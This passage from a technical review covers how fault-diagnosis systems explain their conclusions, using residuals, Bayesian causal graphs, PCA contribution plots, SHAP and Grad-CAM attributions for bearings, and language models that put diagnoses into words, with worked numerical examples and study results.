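| r5, heat transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
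| r6, heat transfer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Residual r3 uses a virtual sensor in place of TC 114, so a fault in TC 114 alone would have left r3 at zero. Since r3 was active, TC 114 alone cannot be the cause. In the same way, r5 rules out TC 119 and r6 rules out TC 116. Only TC 117 and the flow meter affect all five residuals.

The five active residuals cannot distinguish a faulty flow meter from a biased TC 117, so the distinction must come from an inactive residual. The gap in the numbering suggests that r4 is the version of the heat-transfer relation that omits TC 117. If so, a faulty flow meter would have activated r4, but a biased TC 117 would not. The economizer itself needs a different argument. Fouling reduces heat transfer, but the heat one stream loses still equals the heat the other gains, so on ordinary physics r1 should have stayed near zero.

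Operators can run this kind of reasoning forwards by assuming the fault, working out which residuals it should set off, and comparing them with those observed. Dave and colleagues regard this as the natural way for an operator to test a diagnosis, and wanted the system to supply the information needed to do it.

### What the language model told the operator

To supply it, they connected PRO-AID to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that newer ones have since replaced. The design gave GPT-4 a list of sensors and possible faults, the dependencies of each residual, and the current results, so that operators could ask questions in ordinary language.

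When the researchers asked for the diagnosis, the answer correctly named TC 117 and listed the five residuals with the sensors used in each. It ended with a combined list of every real sensor in those residuals, which Dave and colleagues say helps operators examine each implicated sensor closely. But the residuals had already ruled out three of the five sensors on that list, so an operator who followed it would have inspected TC 114, TC 116 and TC 119 unnecessarily. A useful list would have included only the two sensors that all the residuals share.

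The researchers then asked why the other faults had been ruled out. The answer was that they did not match the signature of the diagnosed fault, F6, because they would have triggered a different set of residuals. That is true of every rejected fault in any system with unique signatures. The answer did not name a residual that would have differed, so an operator has nothing to look up. It listed F1 to F4 and F7 to F9 as ruled out but did not mention F5. It also left out r4, which probably distinguishes the thermocouple from the flow meter.

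The data contained enough for a better answer: "A fault in TC 119 would have left r5 at zero, and r5 is active." This answer is short and checkable. A program can produce it without a language model by comparing the signature of each rejected fault with the observed pattern and printing the residuals that differ.

Finally, the researchers asked about individual sensors. For TC 117, the language model reported a sudden rise in both the average reading and its spread after the eleventh data point, and concluded that there might be a fault. For TC 119, which was healthy, it reported a steadily rising average, readings that were "becoming less consistent over time" and a less uniform frequency content, yet concluded that the sensor was operating normally. Dave and colleagues count this as a correct determination based on the metrics. The conclusion was correct, but most of the evidence in the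 answer suggests a fault. The contrast between TC 117's sudden jump and TC 119's gradual drift might have justified the conclusion, but the answer did not mention it.

Even the jump in the reading at TC 117 is weak evidence of an instrument fault by itself, because hotter sodium would also have raised the reading. The instrument is suspect because the other readings do not fit a real change in temperature, and only the residuals show this mismatch.

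This case shows that a physical model can produce a sound diagnosis while the explanation given to the operator leaves out the reasons the diagnosis is sound. It involved only one injected fault, of a kind the program already knew, so it does not establish how often such answers go wrong.

### Causal graphs and the evidence for each fault

A residual identifies which parts may be faulty, but not how a fault in one part produces an alarm somewhere else. A causal graph shows this with arrows that run from faults through intermediate effects to the signs that sensors detect. A Bayesian network adds the probability of each value of a variable, given the values of its direct causes. A program can use these probabilities to calculate how likely each fault is, given the sensor readings. Lacave and Díez note that people tend to interpret events as causes and effects, which makes causal models easier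 for users to follow.

The most obvious explanation to draw from a causal graph is the propagation path, the chain of arrows from the proposed fault to the alarm. For example, the graph in *A platform for causal knowledge representation and inference in industrial fault diagnosis* (Bu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) has an arrow with a strength of 0.9 from the shutdown of one condensate pump to low pressure at the outlet of another. An operator can check any step in the path that has a sensor or gauge.

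A path shows that a fault could have caused the alarm. To show that this fault is a better candidate than another with a path to the same alarm, the explanation also needs the evidence for and against each fault. Bu and colleagues work through a small example with two faults and three signs, in which the second fault can take two forms. At first, sign 5 is abnormal and signs 3 and 6 are normal. The program multiplies how common each fault is by the chance that it would produce each observation, then converts the products into shares of the total.

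| Candidate | How common | Sign 3 normal | Sign 5 abnormal | Sign 6 normal | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.006 | 13% |
| Fault 2, form one | 0.1 | No link | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 54% |
| Fault 2, form two | 0.3 | No link | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 33% |

Each row is an explanation. For example, the second form of Fault 2 is the most common of the three, but it would make sign 6 abnormal nine times out of ten, and sign 6 is normal. When sign 6 turns abnormal, the figures in that column become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and the shares become 2, 15 and 82 per cent. Sign 6, which had been the strongest evidence against that form, is now the strongest evidence for it. If a fourth sign then appears that Fault 1 cannot cause, the program rules out Fault 1.

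A technician can use such a table to decide what to recheck. Here it is sign 6, because the leading diagnosis depends on it. Lacave and Díez recommend that an explanation tool also report which findings oppose a conclusion, which findings would be needed to support a conclusion the system did not reach, and what the system would have concluded if an observation had been different. The same arithmetic can produce all three.

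Probabilistic systems can also define the best explanation as the most probable assignment of values to a whole set of variables, often called the most probable explanation. It includes the fault and every intermediate effect, but its fault can differ from the most likely one. In an invented example, a leak has a probability of 40 per cent and can unfold in only one way, while a worn pump has a probability of 60 per cent, split equally between causing low flow and causing overheating. The most probable explanation is the leak, at 40 per cent against 30 for each of the pump explanations, although the pump is the more likely fault. A technician deciding what to open first needs the probability of each fault, and may be misled by the most probable explanation.

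### Twenty-four faults at Ningde

Bu and colleagues tested their system on the secondary circuit, the steam and feedwater side, of unit 1 at the Ningde nuclear power plant in China. Real faults at such plants are too rare to train a classifier on, so experts built the graph from their own knowledge. The graph has 24 faults, 141 other variables and 1,192 causal links. The data came from the plant's simulator, and each of the 24 test cases involved one fault.

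The program splits the graph into one part for each fault. When abnormal signs appear, it discards the faults that cannot account for all of them, ranks the rest by probability, and repeats the process as more appear. In the case that Bu and colleagues describe in detail, a condensate extraction pump, which returns condensed steam to the feedwater system, began to close at the thirteenth second.

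One second later, the only abnormal sign was low pressure at the inlet of a feedwater heater. Sixteen faults could have caused it. The program ranked a failed condenser vacuum pump first, at 61 per cent, and the true fault second, at 36. At the sixteenth second, a failure signal from another condensate pump ruled out the vacuum pump, and the true fault ranked first at 54 per cent, with the next candidate at 46. At the seventeenth second, further signs appeared, and only the true fault could account for all the signs.

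For two seconds, the system would have shown an operator a path from the vacuum pump to the low pressure. The arrows on that path were correct, since a failed vacuum pump can cause low pressure, but they were not evidence that it had done so in this case. The operator would have had to rely on the probability of 61 per cent and the list of rival diagnoses to see that it was too soon to act.

All 24 cases ended with the correct diagnosis, 17 of them as soon as the first abnormal sign arrived. In six cases the true fault was not at the top of the list at that point, but it reached the top by the fourth update. One case took twelve updates to confirm.

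The test covered only faults that were in the graph, one at a time. This favours the program, which discards any fault that cannot explain every abnormal sign. If two unrelated faults occurred together, neither might explain all the signs, and the program could discard both. A false alarm from an unrelated sensor could also eliminate the right answer. The notation lets experts add a default cause to a sign for such cases, but the test included none. The percentages also depend on the experts' estimates, and Bu and colleagues name the accuracy of that knowledge as a subject for further work.

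### When the model does not match the machine

De Kleer and Williams state the central assumption of troubleshooting, which is that the model is correct. Every difference between the model and the machine is therefore treated as a sign of a broken part. A scientist who found the same difference might conclude that the machine was fine and the model needed changing. A conflict set can't show whether the fault is in the machine or the model.

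For the sodium loop, PRO-AID uses approximate equations whose parameters engineers fit to past data. If the economizer's behaviour changed slowly for a harmless reason, the residuals would move away from zero, and the explanation would report a sensor or component fault in the same words it uses for a real one. A technician could check for this by looking at the residuals from a period when the equipment was known to be healthy. To help with that check, the explanation would have to include not only the active residuals but also when the engineers last fitted the model and how large the residuals normally are.

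Faults that come and go cause a different problem. The General Diagnostic Engine assumes that a component behaves the same way throughout the diagnosis. Suppose M1 in the circuit fails while somebody measures F, but works again by the time a technician measures M1's output and finds the correct value of 6. The program will clear M1 and treat A1 as the most likely fault. Although every step will be valid, the explanation will direct the technician to the wrong part.

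Explanations also get harder to read as machines get bigger. The circuit has five components and 32 combinations of working and broken parts, and each added component doubles that number. The program avoids listing them all by keeping only the minimal conflicts and diagnoses, but Roos notes that finding minimal hitting sets is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. De Kleer and Williams warn that in complex systems a single symptom can produce many conflicts, including one that contains every component. A technician given that conflict as a reason learns only that something in the machine is broken.

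Causal graphs have the same problem. The Ningde system's graph has 1,192 links, too many for an operator to read, so the system shows only those that connect the current signs to a possible fault. This is safer than hiding the most certain steps, as some rule-based programs did, because it keeps every link that the diagnosis depends on. But a fault that spreads through a whole plant still leaves a long path, and the operator has to find the one or two steps that would distinguish it from other possible faults.

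### Models that language models build

Experts take a long time to write these models, which was also the obstacle to adding causal knowledge to rule-based systems. Recent research has tried using language models for part of the work. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2025) used GPT-4 to turn a description of a nuclear plant's auxiliary feedwater system into a functional model. The model starts with the system's goal and breaks it down into the functions that the goal requires, then subfunctions, components, and the conditions each component must meet. AND and OR gates record whether a function needs all of the items below it or only one.

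When an operator asks what a failed component will affect, the language model passes the question to an ordinary program that traces the graph upwards and then puts the result into words. The explanation is faithful to the graph, so its accuracy about the plant depends on whether the graph is right.

Over five runs, the language model extracted between 93 and 100 per cent of each type of element correctly. It was least accurate on gates, getting about 31 of 33 right on average. A wrong gate can seriously mislead the operator. In this system, one subfunction needs all three of its water tanks, so the tanks belong under an AND gate. Suppose one tank has failed and the other two each have a 90 per cent chance of working. The AND gate multiplies the three chances, so the subfunction has zero chance of succeeding. If the model had an OR gate there instead, the program would calculate a 99 per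 cent chance of success, suggesting to the operator that the failed tank hardly matters. Marandi and colleagues warn that even one missing element can break the chain of reasoning, and they want experts to review every model.

A year later, *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) covered a larger system, the emergency low-pressure coolant injection at Millstone Point Unit 1, a decommissioned American reactor. This time the language model, GPT-4o, built the graph one layer at a time and received only the passages of documentation relevant to each layer. GPT-4o reproduced all the goals, functions and subfunctions of the reference model in every run. It missed one to three components per run, and 89 to 96 per cent of the gates connecting subfunctions to components were correct.

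The researchers also scored each graph as a whole, with 100 for a perfect match to the reference model. The average was 90.4 when the language model expanded one item at a time and 86.4 when it expanded fifteen together. They estimate that the method cuts the work from months to days. The scores measure how closely a graph resembles the reference model, but not how many questions about failures it would answer wrongly, which depends on where the errors fall. Both studies used older language models, so current ones may well make fewer mistakes.

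Software can catch some of the errors before an engineer sees the model. *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) divides the errors into broken syntax, violations of the field's rules for a valid model, and content that does not match the description. Automatic checks work well for syntax and explicit rules. An OR gate in place of an AND gate passes both checks because either gate is allowed there. An engineer has to find that error by comparing the model with the plant's drawings.

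## Explanations that point to the measurements behind a diagnosis

Many plants have neither expert rules nor a physical model, but they have years of sensor readings. Software can learn from these readings what normal operation or each fault looks like, then report which measurements led to its conclusion. This kind of explanation, called an attribution, gives each input a score. Plants that monitor many sensors statistically usually show it as a contribution plot, a bar chart with one bar per sensor.

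### Contribution plots

Statistical monitoring relies on many sensor readings in a plant rising and falling together. When the load on a pump rises, for example, the motor current and several temperatures rise with it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these shared patterns in a record of normal operation. It rescales each sensor's readings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then finds the combination of sensors that accounts for most of the variation, then the combination that accounts for most of what is left, and so on. These combinations are called principal components. An engineer keeps the first few and treats the rest as noise.

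A new set of readings x then splits into two parts:

x = x̂ + x̃

Here x̂ is the closest set of readings that fits the retained patterns, and x̃ is what is left over. Each entry in x̃ is a residual, with a statistical model of the healthy machine in place of a physical one. The squared prediction error (SPE) adds up the squares of the residuals:

SPE = x̃₁² + x̃₂² + … + x̃ₙ²

The software raises an alarm when the SPE exceeds a limit calculated from normal data. The SPE is a single number for the whole plant, so the alarm doesn't show where to look. A contribution plot shows how much each sensor adds to the SPE, on the assumption that the fault affects the sensors that add the most. In 2013, *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, by Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, described these plots as by far the most popular way to find the cause of such an alarm, because they are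 easy to set up and need no records of past faults.

### How blame spreads to healthy sensors

Suppose three temperature sensors normally move together, so that their rescaled readings are always equal. One develops a fault and reads 3 while the others read 0. The closest set of equal readings is 1 for each sensor, the average of the three. The residuals are therefore 2, −1 and −1, and the contributions are 4, 1 and 1. The two healthy sensors account for a third of the SPE, although their readings are normal.

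If there are only two sensors and they read 3 and 0, the closest equal readings are 1.5 and 1.5. The residuals are 1.5 and −1.5, and each sensor contributes 2.25, so the plot cannot show which one is faulty. A real rise in temperature with the second sensor stuck would produce the same readings as a fault in the first.

Researchers call this spreading of blame *smearing*. Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, demonstrated it using the heating jacket temperature, heating coil temperature and heat supply pressure from an industrial batch process. They built a model from 45 normal batches and tested it on a simulated batch in which the jacket temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through. The coil temperature followed its usual course exactly, but its residuals also became large. PCA compresses all the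 readings into a few scores and calculates every expected value from those scores, so one unusual reading changes the expected values for the other sensors.

An engineer in a real plant might hesitate to rule out a fault in the coil sensor, because when two out of three linked readings jump, the third sensor may be stuck. In the example with three temperature sensors, readings of 3, 3 and 0 give contributions of 1, 1 and 4, so the sensor with the normal reading has the tallest bar. The plot points to the correct sensor if that one is stuck, but not if the other two are faulty.

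A healthy sensor can also have a taller bar than the only faulty one. Suppose the readings a, b and c of three healthy sensors always satisfy 2a + 2b + c = 0, and a fault adds 9 to c when all three readings should be 0. The readings are then 0, 0 and 9, and the residuals are 2, 2 and 1. The contributions are 4, 4 and 1, so the faulty sensor has the shortest bar. A larger fault would raise all three bars in the same proportion, so the plot would still be misleading. These numbers are invented, but *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (Alcala and Qin, 2008) gives the counterexample they follow.

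### What reconstruction repairs

Alcala and Qin proposed a different score, the reconstruction-based contribution. It measures how far the SPE would fall if one sensor's reading could take whatever value best fits the others:

RBCᵢ = x̃ᵢ² / cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the fraction of a change in sensor i that remains in its own residual. With the three temperature sensors, a change of 3 left a residual of 2, so c is 2/3 and the scores are 6, 1.5 and 1.5. Changing the first reading from 3 to 0 would remove the whole SPE of 6, while changing either of the others could remove at most 1.5. The scores still attribute part of the fault to the healthy sensors. With two sensors, both scores are 4.5, so they are still tied.

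The repair matters when the sensors have different values of c. Alcala and Qin proved that if one sensor is faulty and the others read exactly their averages, no healthy sensor can score higher than the faulty one, though it can tie. In the example with 2a + 2b + c = 0, all three sensors score 9 because changing any one reading can make the equation true again. The plot no longer points to the wrong sensor, but it still doesn't show which one is faulty.

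Real readings also contain normal variation, so they tested both scores on 2,000 simulated faults, each in one of six sensors. When the SPE detected a fault, the faulty sensor had the tallest bar 78.3 per cent of the time with ordinary contributions and 90.9 per cent with reconstruction.

Neither score is reliable when two sensors fail together. In simulations by Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, ordinary contributions to the SPE identified the right pair at most 7 per cent of the time. Choosing the sensors whose rescaled readings were furthest from normal worked better overall than any of the contribution methods, which were better only for small faults in a single sensor. But the simulations favoured looking at the readings directly because every fault was an offset added to a reading, whereas a stuck sensor can show an ordinary value. The researchers also found that the pattern of contributions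 depends on how many components the engineer keeps, and they advise using contributions only where the components have a sound physical meaning.

Westerhuis and colleagues recommend two additions that would help an operator check the result. The first is a limit on each bar, based on the normal size of that sensor's residuals, since the model always fits some sensors badly. The second is the flagged sensor's curve over time, drawn beside its average curve from normal batches. The curve shows whether a reading was too high or too low, which is lost when the residuals are squared, and whether the reading jumped or drifted. A language model that turns the bars into sentences also needs these limits and curves.

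### Shapley values

The SPE is already a sum with one term for each sensor. A trained classifier rarely offers such a convenient breakdown, because the effect of one input usually depends on the others. The most common solution comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the classifier's output, such as its probability that a pump is faulty. The value for input i is

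φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out input i. Here v(S) is the expected output when the classifier has only the inputs in S, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in expected output when input i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight that makes the sum equal to the average of that change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

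In an invented example, a classifier gives an average fault probability of 10 per cent. The probability is 50 per cent given only the vibration reading, 20 per cent given only the temperature, and 90 per cent given both.

| Order of arrival | Added by vibration | Added by temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration first | 40 points | 40 points |
| Temperature first | 70 points | 10 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 55 points | 25 points |

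The two values add up to 80 points, the difference between this prediction and the average one. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) gives this as the general rule for SHAP, the usual software version of the method.

A classifier cannot normally run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from a set of comparison data. The scores therefore depend on that data. A motor current that is normal at full load may get a high score if most of the comparison data comes from an idling machine. The method also needs much more computation as inputs are added. Ten inputs form 1,024 possible groups, and a vibration recording with 2,000 samples forms far more than any computer could try, so the software has to approximate the scores.

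In *Explainable artificial intelligence in fault detection and diagnosis*, Maged, Haridy and colleagues (2026) found that SHAP and simpler feature-importance scores were the most widely used methods in the field, although computing demands and limited real-time performance remained problems.

*Integrating Explainable AI into Two-Tier ML Models for Trustworthy Aircraft Landing Gear*, presented by KN, Perrusquia and colleagues in January 2025, describes a typical application. They simulated 370 failure scenarios in an aircraft's landing gear and explained the classifier's output with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around a single case. In their example, the scores show that raised fluid temperature and small fluctuations in pump speed triggered a warning of pump failure, so technicians can inspect the causes directly. But the scores can't distinguish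 between faults that produce the same readings. The pump may have heated the fluid, the fluid may have overheated for another reason, or the temperature sensor may be wrong. KN and colleagues caution that such scores are not automatically useful, and that explanations need to refer to operating thresholds and known engineering limits.

### Heat maps from gradients

Many vibration classifiers work on a spectrogram of the recording, an image with time along one axis, frequency along the other, and brightness showing the energy at each point. A convolutional network then passes small filters over the image to produce *feature maps*, each of which records where a learned pattern appears.

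Grad-CAM uses those feature maps to draw a saliency map. For a chosen fault with score y, it first calculates how sensitive the score is to each feature map Aₖ, averaged over the map's Z positions:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

It then adds the maps together with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

L = ReLU( Σ αₖAₖ )

The result is a heat map of the areas that raised the score. The last step removes negative values, so the map omits evidence against the fault, which Shapley values would include.

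Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, applied a related method, Integrated Gradients, to recordings from three vibration sensors and a microphone. This method changes the input gradually from a baseline, here the average healthy spectrogram, to the actual recording, and adds up the gradients along the way. Even experts found the raw heat maps difficult to interpret, so the researchers reduced each sensor's map from 12,800 points to a grid of 20 cells. The grid has four frequency bands and five intervals of a tenth of a second, and each cell keeps the highest score within it.

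The system learned without fault labels by grouping similar recordings, and the grid showed how each group differed from the others. An expert still had to work out whether "high frequencies in the second interval" meant a weak spring or a worn damper.

### What a damaged bearing should sound like

For rolling bearings, engineers can calculate what to look for. When a ball rolls over a pit in the fixed outer ring, the impact makes the surrounding metal ring briefly. With n balls of diameter d, spaced around a circle of diameter D, the impacts occur at a frequency of

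f = (n/2) × (rpm/60) × (1 − (d/D) cos θ)

The angle θ describes the direction in which the balls press on the rings, and is zero for a simple ball bearing under a purely radial load. Much of the research uses public recordings from a test bench at Case Western Reserve University, whose bearing has 9 balls and a diameter ratio d/D of 0.203. At 1,797 revolutions per minute, the shaft turns 29.95 times a second, and

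f = 4.5 × 29.95 × (1 − 0.203) ≈ 107.4 Hz

The ring of balls travels around the bearing about 12 times a second, a little less than half the shaft speed, and nine balls cross the pit on each trip.

A classifier for this bearing might take 12,000 raw vibration samples a second, and an attribution might show that sample 700 was important. No theory predicts anything about sample 700, because its number depends only on when the recording began. A technician could look for highlighted samples about 112 apart, the interval between impacts, but noise tends to hide the pattern. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CS-SHAP*, computed attributions over time for simulated signals whose impact rates they had chosen, and the attributions gave no useful insight.

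In an ordinary frequency spectrum, most of the energy appears at the frequencies where the metal rings, around 3,000 Hz in these recordings, and the impact rate appears only as the spacing between small neighbouring peaks. Engineers therefore trace the outline of the vibration, called its envelope, which rises and falls with each impact. *A Time-Frequency-Condition Multimodal Fusion Foundation Model for Universal Rotating-Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2026) uses measurements of the envelope's spectrum because they make the fault frequencies stand out.

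A technician can compare an attribution over the envelope spectrum with the fault frequency that physics predicts, here about 107 Hz. If the scores are high near that frequency and its multiples, the classifier is using the evidence an engineer would look for. The predicted frequency changes with shaft speed, as *Optimized Spectral Fault Receptive Fields for Diagnosis-Informed Prognosis* (2025) also notes, so at half the speed the technician should look near 54 Hz.

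### Scoring networks against the physics

Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, produced such attributions for networks trained on raw vibration by adding a fixed calculation that turns an envelope spectrum back into the original signal before it reaches the trained network. The network still receives the same input, so it needs no retraining, but the attribution method can now score each frequency in the envelope. They then measured what share of the total attribution fell within 2 per cent of the outer-race frequency and its multiples, a tolerance they allowed because real bearings deviate slightly from the formula.

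They trained three networks on healthy bearings and on bearings with artificial damage, all at 1,500 revolutions per minute. They then tested the networks on real damage, first at the same speed and then at 900 revolutions per minute. They compared the networks with a simple rule that reports a fault when enough of the envelope's energy lies at the expected frequencies.

| Method | Artificial faults found | Real faults found | Real faults found at 900 rpm | Alarms that were correct at 900 rpm |
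|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 95.6% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| LSTM, a network for sequences | 99.3% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Fully connected network | 99.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Envelope rule | 81.5% | 75.1% | 84.4% | 65.7% |

The number of faults found in the training data did not distinguish the three networks, but their attributions did. On faults with clear peaks in the envelope spectrum, the convolutional network placed the largest share of its attribution on the expected frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The networks ranked in the same order on real damage. With only three networks, the orders would match by chance one time in six, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. The envelope rule's figures make it look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose its threshold separately for each dataset.

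A diagnosis with a low share can still be correct. Some real faults produce no clear peak in the envelope spectrum, and the networks detected some of these from other features. An engineer who rejected every diagnosis with a low share would discard the cases where the network does better than the traditional method.

CS-SHAP, which Chen and colleagues introduced two years later, plots the attribution on a grid, with impact rate on one axis and ringing frequency on the other. This separates faults that look alike on one axis. In the Case Western data, for instance, inner-race and ball faults both make the metal ring at around 3,300 to 3,500 Hz, and an attribution over ordinary frequencies gave contradictory scores in that range. The grid distinguished the two faults by their impact rates.

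The method also showed that the classifier labelled a bearing healthy partly because the signs of inner-race and outer-race damage were missing. A technician can confirm their absence. Another reason was a steady tone at 360 Hz, which is harder to judge. The frequency that a damaged race produces can be calculated from the bearing's dimensions, but there is no such calculation for a healthy bearing, so the tone may come from something else on the test bench.

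Chen and colleagues tested the 2026 bearing classifier that estimates the fault frequency. When the estimate was within 5 Hz of the calculated value, only 0.03 per cent of fault labels were wrong, compared with 15.31 per cent when it was more than 20 Hz away. Comparing the two frequencies does not help with missed faults, because the estimate is often wrong when the label is. Each recording lasted only 16 milliseconds, long enough for about one impact, so the network must have inferred the frequency from other features of the signal.

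### Networks that had learned the test rig

In 2021, the annual conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society published *Interpretation of Deep Learning Models in Bearing Fault Diagnosis* by Liefstingh, Taal and colleagues, most of them researchers at the bearing maker SKF. They trained two convolutional networks to recognise the location and size of bearing damage in spectrograms from the Case Western test bench. The networks scored 94.8 and 96.9 per cent.

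Grad-CAM highlighted horizontal bands in the spectrograms. These were frequencies at which the test bench itself tends to vibrate, and they depend on the housing, the mounting and the position of the sensor. To find out whether the networks relied on them, the researchers edited the images in two ways, much as later tests of faithfulness delete parts of an input:

- **Removing the timing.** They replaced each row of the image with its average, which erased any trace of repeated impacts but kept the overall level of each frequency. Accuracy hardly changed.
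- **Removing the frequency profile.** They scaled every row to the same energy, which kept the timing but erased the differences between frequencies. Accuracy collapsed.

The networks were recognising which frequencies were strong on that bench. One of them classified random noise, with high confidence, as a 0.021-inch outer-race defect. The researchers obtained similar results with SKF's data from another machine, where the networks distinguished most defect sizes well but failed to recognise healthy bearings.

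The spectrograms may have contributed to this. Each slice of the image covered 256 samples, or about 21 milliseconds, while impacts from an outer-race fault on that bearing arrive every 9 milliseconds. Every slice therefore blurred at least two impacts, which left the networks little timing information. Liefstingh and colleagues suggest preparing the data to reduce the machine's influence. They also point out that damage can change how a machine resonates, so the loud frequencies may carry some information about the bearing. That information would not transfer to a different machine, or even to the same machine if the sensor were moved.

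Grad-CAM correctly showed what the networks in this study were using, but a technician who took a bright band on the heat map as a sign of bearing damage would have been wrong. An attribution describes the classifier, and it gives information about the machine only if the classifier has learned something true about the machine.

An engineer deciding whether to install a classifier on new pumps can learn a great deal from attributions concentrated at the resonances of the old pumps. A technician with a single suspect bearing needs the envelope spectrum, with a line drawn at the calculated fault frequency. A peak on that line is evidence of a fault whether or not the classifier used it, and a high attribution at that frequency cannot replace a missing peak.

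### Counterfactuals and past cases

A *counterfactual* explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the diagnosis. Reconstruction-based contributions already contain one. For the three temperature sensors, it is that there would have been no alarm if the first sensor had read 0. For vibration data, the 2024 review by Maged and colleagues describes a method by Gwak and colleagues that changes the power at different frequencies and analyses how the classifier's decision boundaries respond. A system could use such tests to report, for example, that a bearing would have been classified as healthy with half as much energy at 107 Hz. A technician could then compare the energy at that frequency with earlier readings from the same bearing.

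The change also has to be physically possible. Removing the peak at 107 Hz might be enough to change the label in a calculation, but real damage would normally also leave peaks at multiples of that frequency. If the network had learned features of the test rig rather than of the damage, the counterfactual would describe those features.

Case-based explanations show the technician a similar fault from the past. The software represents each case as a list of numbers and retrieves the case closest to the new readings. The same review gives the example of a system for aircraft engines with 143 past faults that engineers had correctly diagnosed and fixed. A technician can learn from such a case what an earlier crew found when they opened the engine and which repair worked, information that contribution plots and heat maps don't contain.

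The value of showing a similar past case depends on how the software measures similarity. If the measure gives too much weight to load or speed, the nearest case may have the same operating conditions but a different fault. The records must also be accurate, and workshop data such as Scania's may not be. If a neural network made the diagnosis and the software looked up the case afterwards, the case does not explain the network's reasoning, but it can still serve as a second opinion. A technician who learns that the three closest past cases were all loose mountings has a good reason to check the mounting before replacing the bearing.

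## Explanations written by language models

Operators must work out for themselves what the numbers in a contribution plot or heat map mean for the machine. A language model can explain that meaning in sentences, and it can also make the diagnosis itself. How much readers can rely on the text depends on which of these the model does.

In the simplest design, another program makes the diagnosis and the language model only puts it into words. Dave and colleagues built such a system by connecting a language model to the diagnostic program PRO-AID. In other systems, the model receives both the evidence and a diagnostic tool's answer, and chooses which to follow. In a third design, the model diagnoses the fault itself from the symptoms.

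### A model that only words the diagnosis

In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko tests a strict version of the simplest design. Detectors watch a single channel, such as the level in a tank. When a reading is abnormal, they attribute it to the process, the instrument or corrupted data, or return "undetermined". The language model receives this verdict, the evidence behind it and a list of eight checks the operator could make next, two for each possible verdict. It writes a short explanation and picks one check.

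An ordinary program then tests the reply against six rules:

1. The reply has the required format.
2. It names the cause that the detectors decided on.
3. Every number in the explanation occurs in the facts the model received, allowing for rounding.
4. The recommended check belongs to that cause.
5. No sentence asserts a different cause.
6. The explanation is at most 80 words long.

The third rule accepts a number x, written with d decimals, if the facts contain a number a such that

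|x − a| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

If the facts include a jump of 7.43 times the normal noise, the model may write 7.43, 7.4 or 7, but not 7.5.

When a reply breaks a rule, or the model does not answer, the operator gets a fixed template instead. It gives the verdict and its meaning, the first two lines of evidence, the times and a suitable check. The template follows all six rules, so everything the operator reads does too. When Klymenko simulated failures of the model's server, the template appeared within 10.3 seconds.

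The main test used 260 simulated incidents and four models small enough to run on one graphics card. One model ran in two software frameworks, so the test produced 1,300 explanations. Of these, 1,296 satisfied the rules. The other four, all from a single model, were missing a closing bracket.

The accepted explanations differed mainly in how much information they gave the operator. Only 14 per cent of the smallest model's explanations included a measurement from the evidence, compared with 65 per cent of the largest model's. One of the smallest model's sentences, "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process", only restates the verdict. An explanation from the largest model might also include how far the temperature had moved and that the rate of change was physically plausible. The largest model took about 15 seconds to generate an explanation, compared with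 a quarter of a second for the smallest.

### What the six rules let through

Klymenko rated 50 of the accepted explanations and judged 46 of them faithful to the verdict and its evidence. The other four, all from one model, named a mechanism that the evidence did not show. Three of these attributed a constant bias to a sensor whose readings had become noisier, which could lead a technician to recalibrate the sensor when the actual fault was, say, a loose wire. Two explanations in the sample also stated that a value had been stuck for 40 seconds, but this was the time between the first alarm and the verdict. The number passed the third rule because it occurred in the facts. Klymenko built the system and was the only rater, so the figure of 46 needs confirmation from someone else, preferably operators.

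The rating also treated the detectors' verdicts as correct, but they were wrong in 26 of the 260 incidents. In all 26, every accepted explanation repeated the verdict, as the second rule requires. At least four of these verdicts were "undetermined", which counted as wrong because every incident had a known cause. When the detectors named the wrong cause, the operator received a fluent argument for that cause and a next check from the wrong list, though any measurements quoted were genuine. Such an explanation can be perfectly faithful, and specific figures probably make it more convincing.

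The operator could still discover the mistake by making the recommended check, but only if the result would be different under another cause, which the fourth rule does not require. Suppose the detectors misclassify a drifting thermometer as a real change in temperature. A second thermometer would expose the error, but looking for a recent change in the process might not, since there is usually one to find.

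Letting the language model overrule the detectors is one possible remedy, but in Klymenko's test it would have caused far more errors than it corrected. Given the same evidence without the verdict, the models identified the cause in 47 to 59 per cent of incidents, against 90 per cent for the detectors. With only the raw readings, they identified it in 5 to 41 per cent, and two of the models attributed the fault to the instrument nearly every time. The best model, working from the evidence, was right in 9 of the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, but it disagreed with them in 89 of the 234 that they got right.

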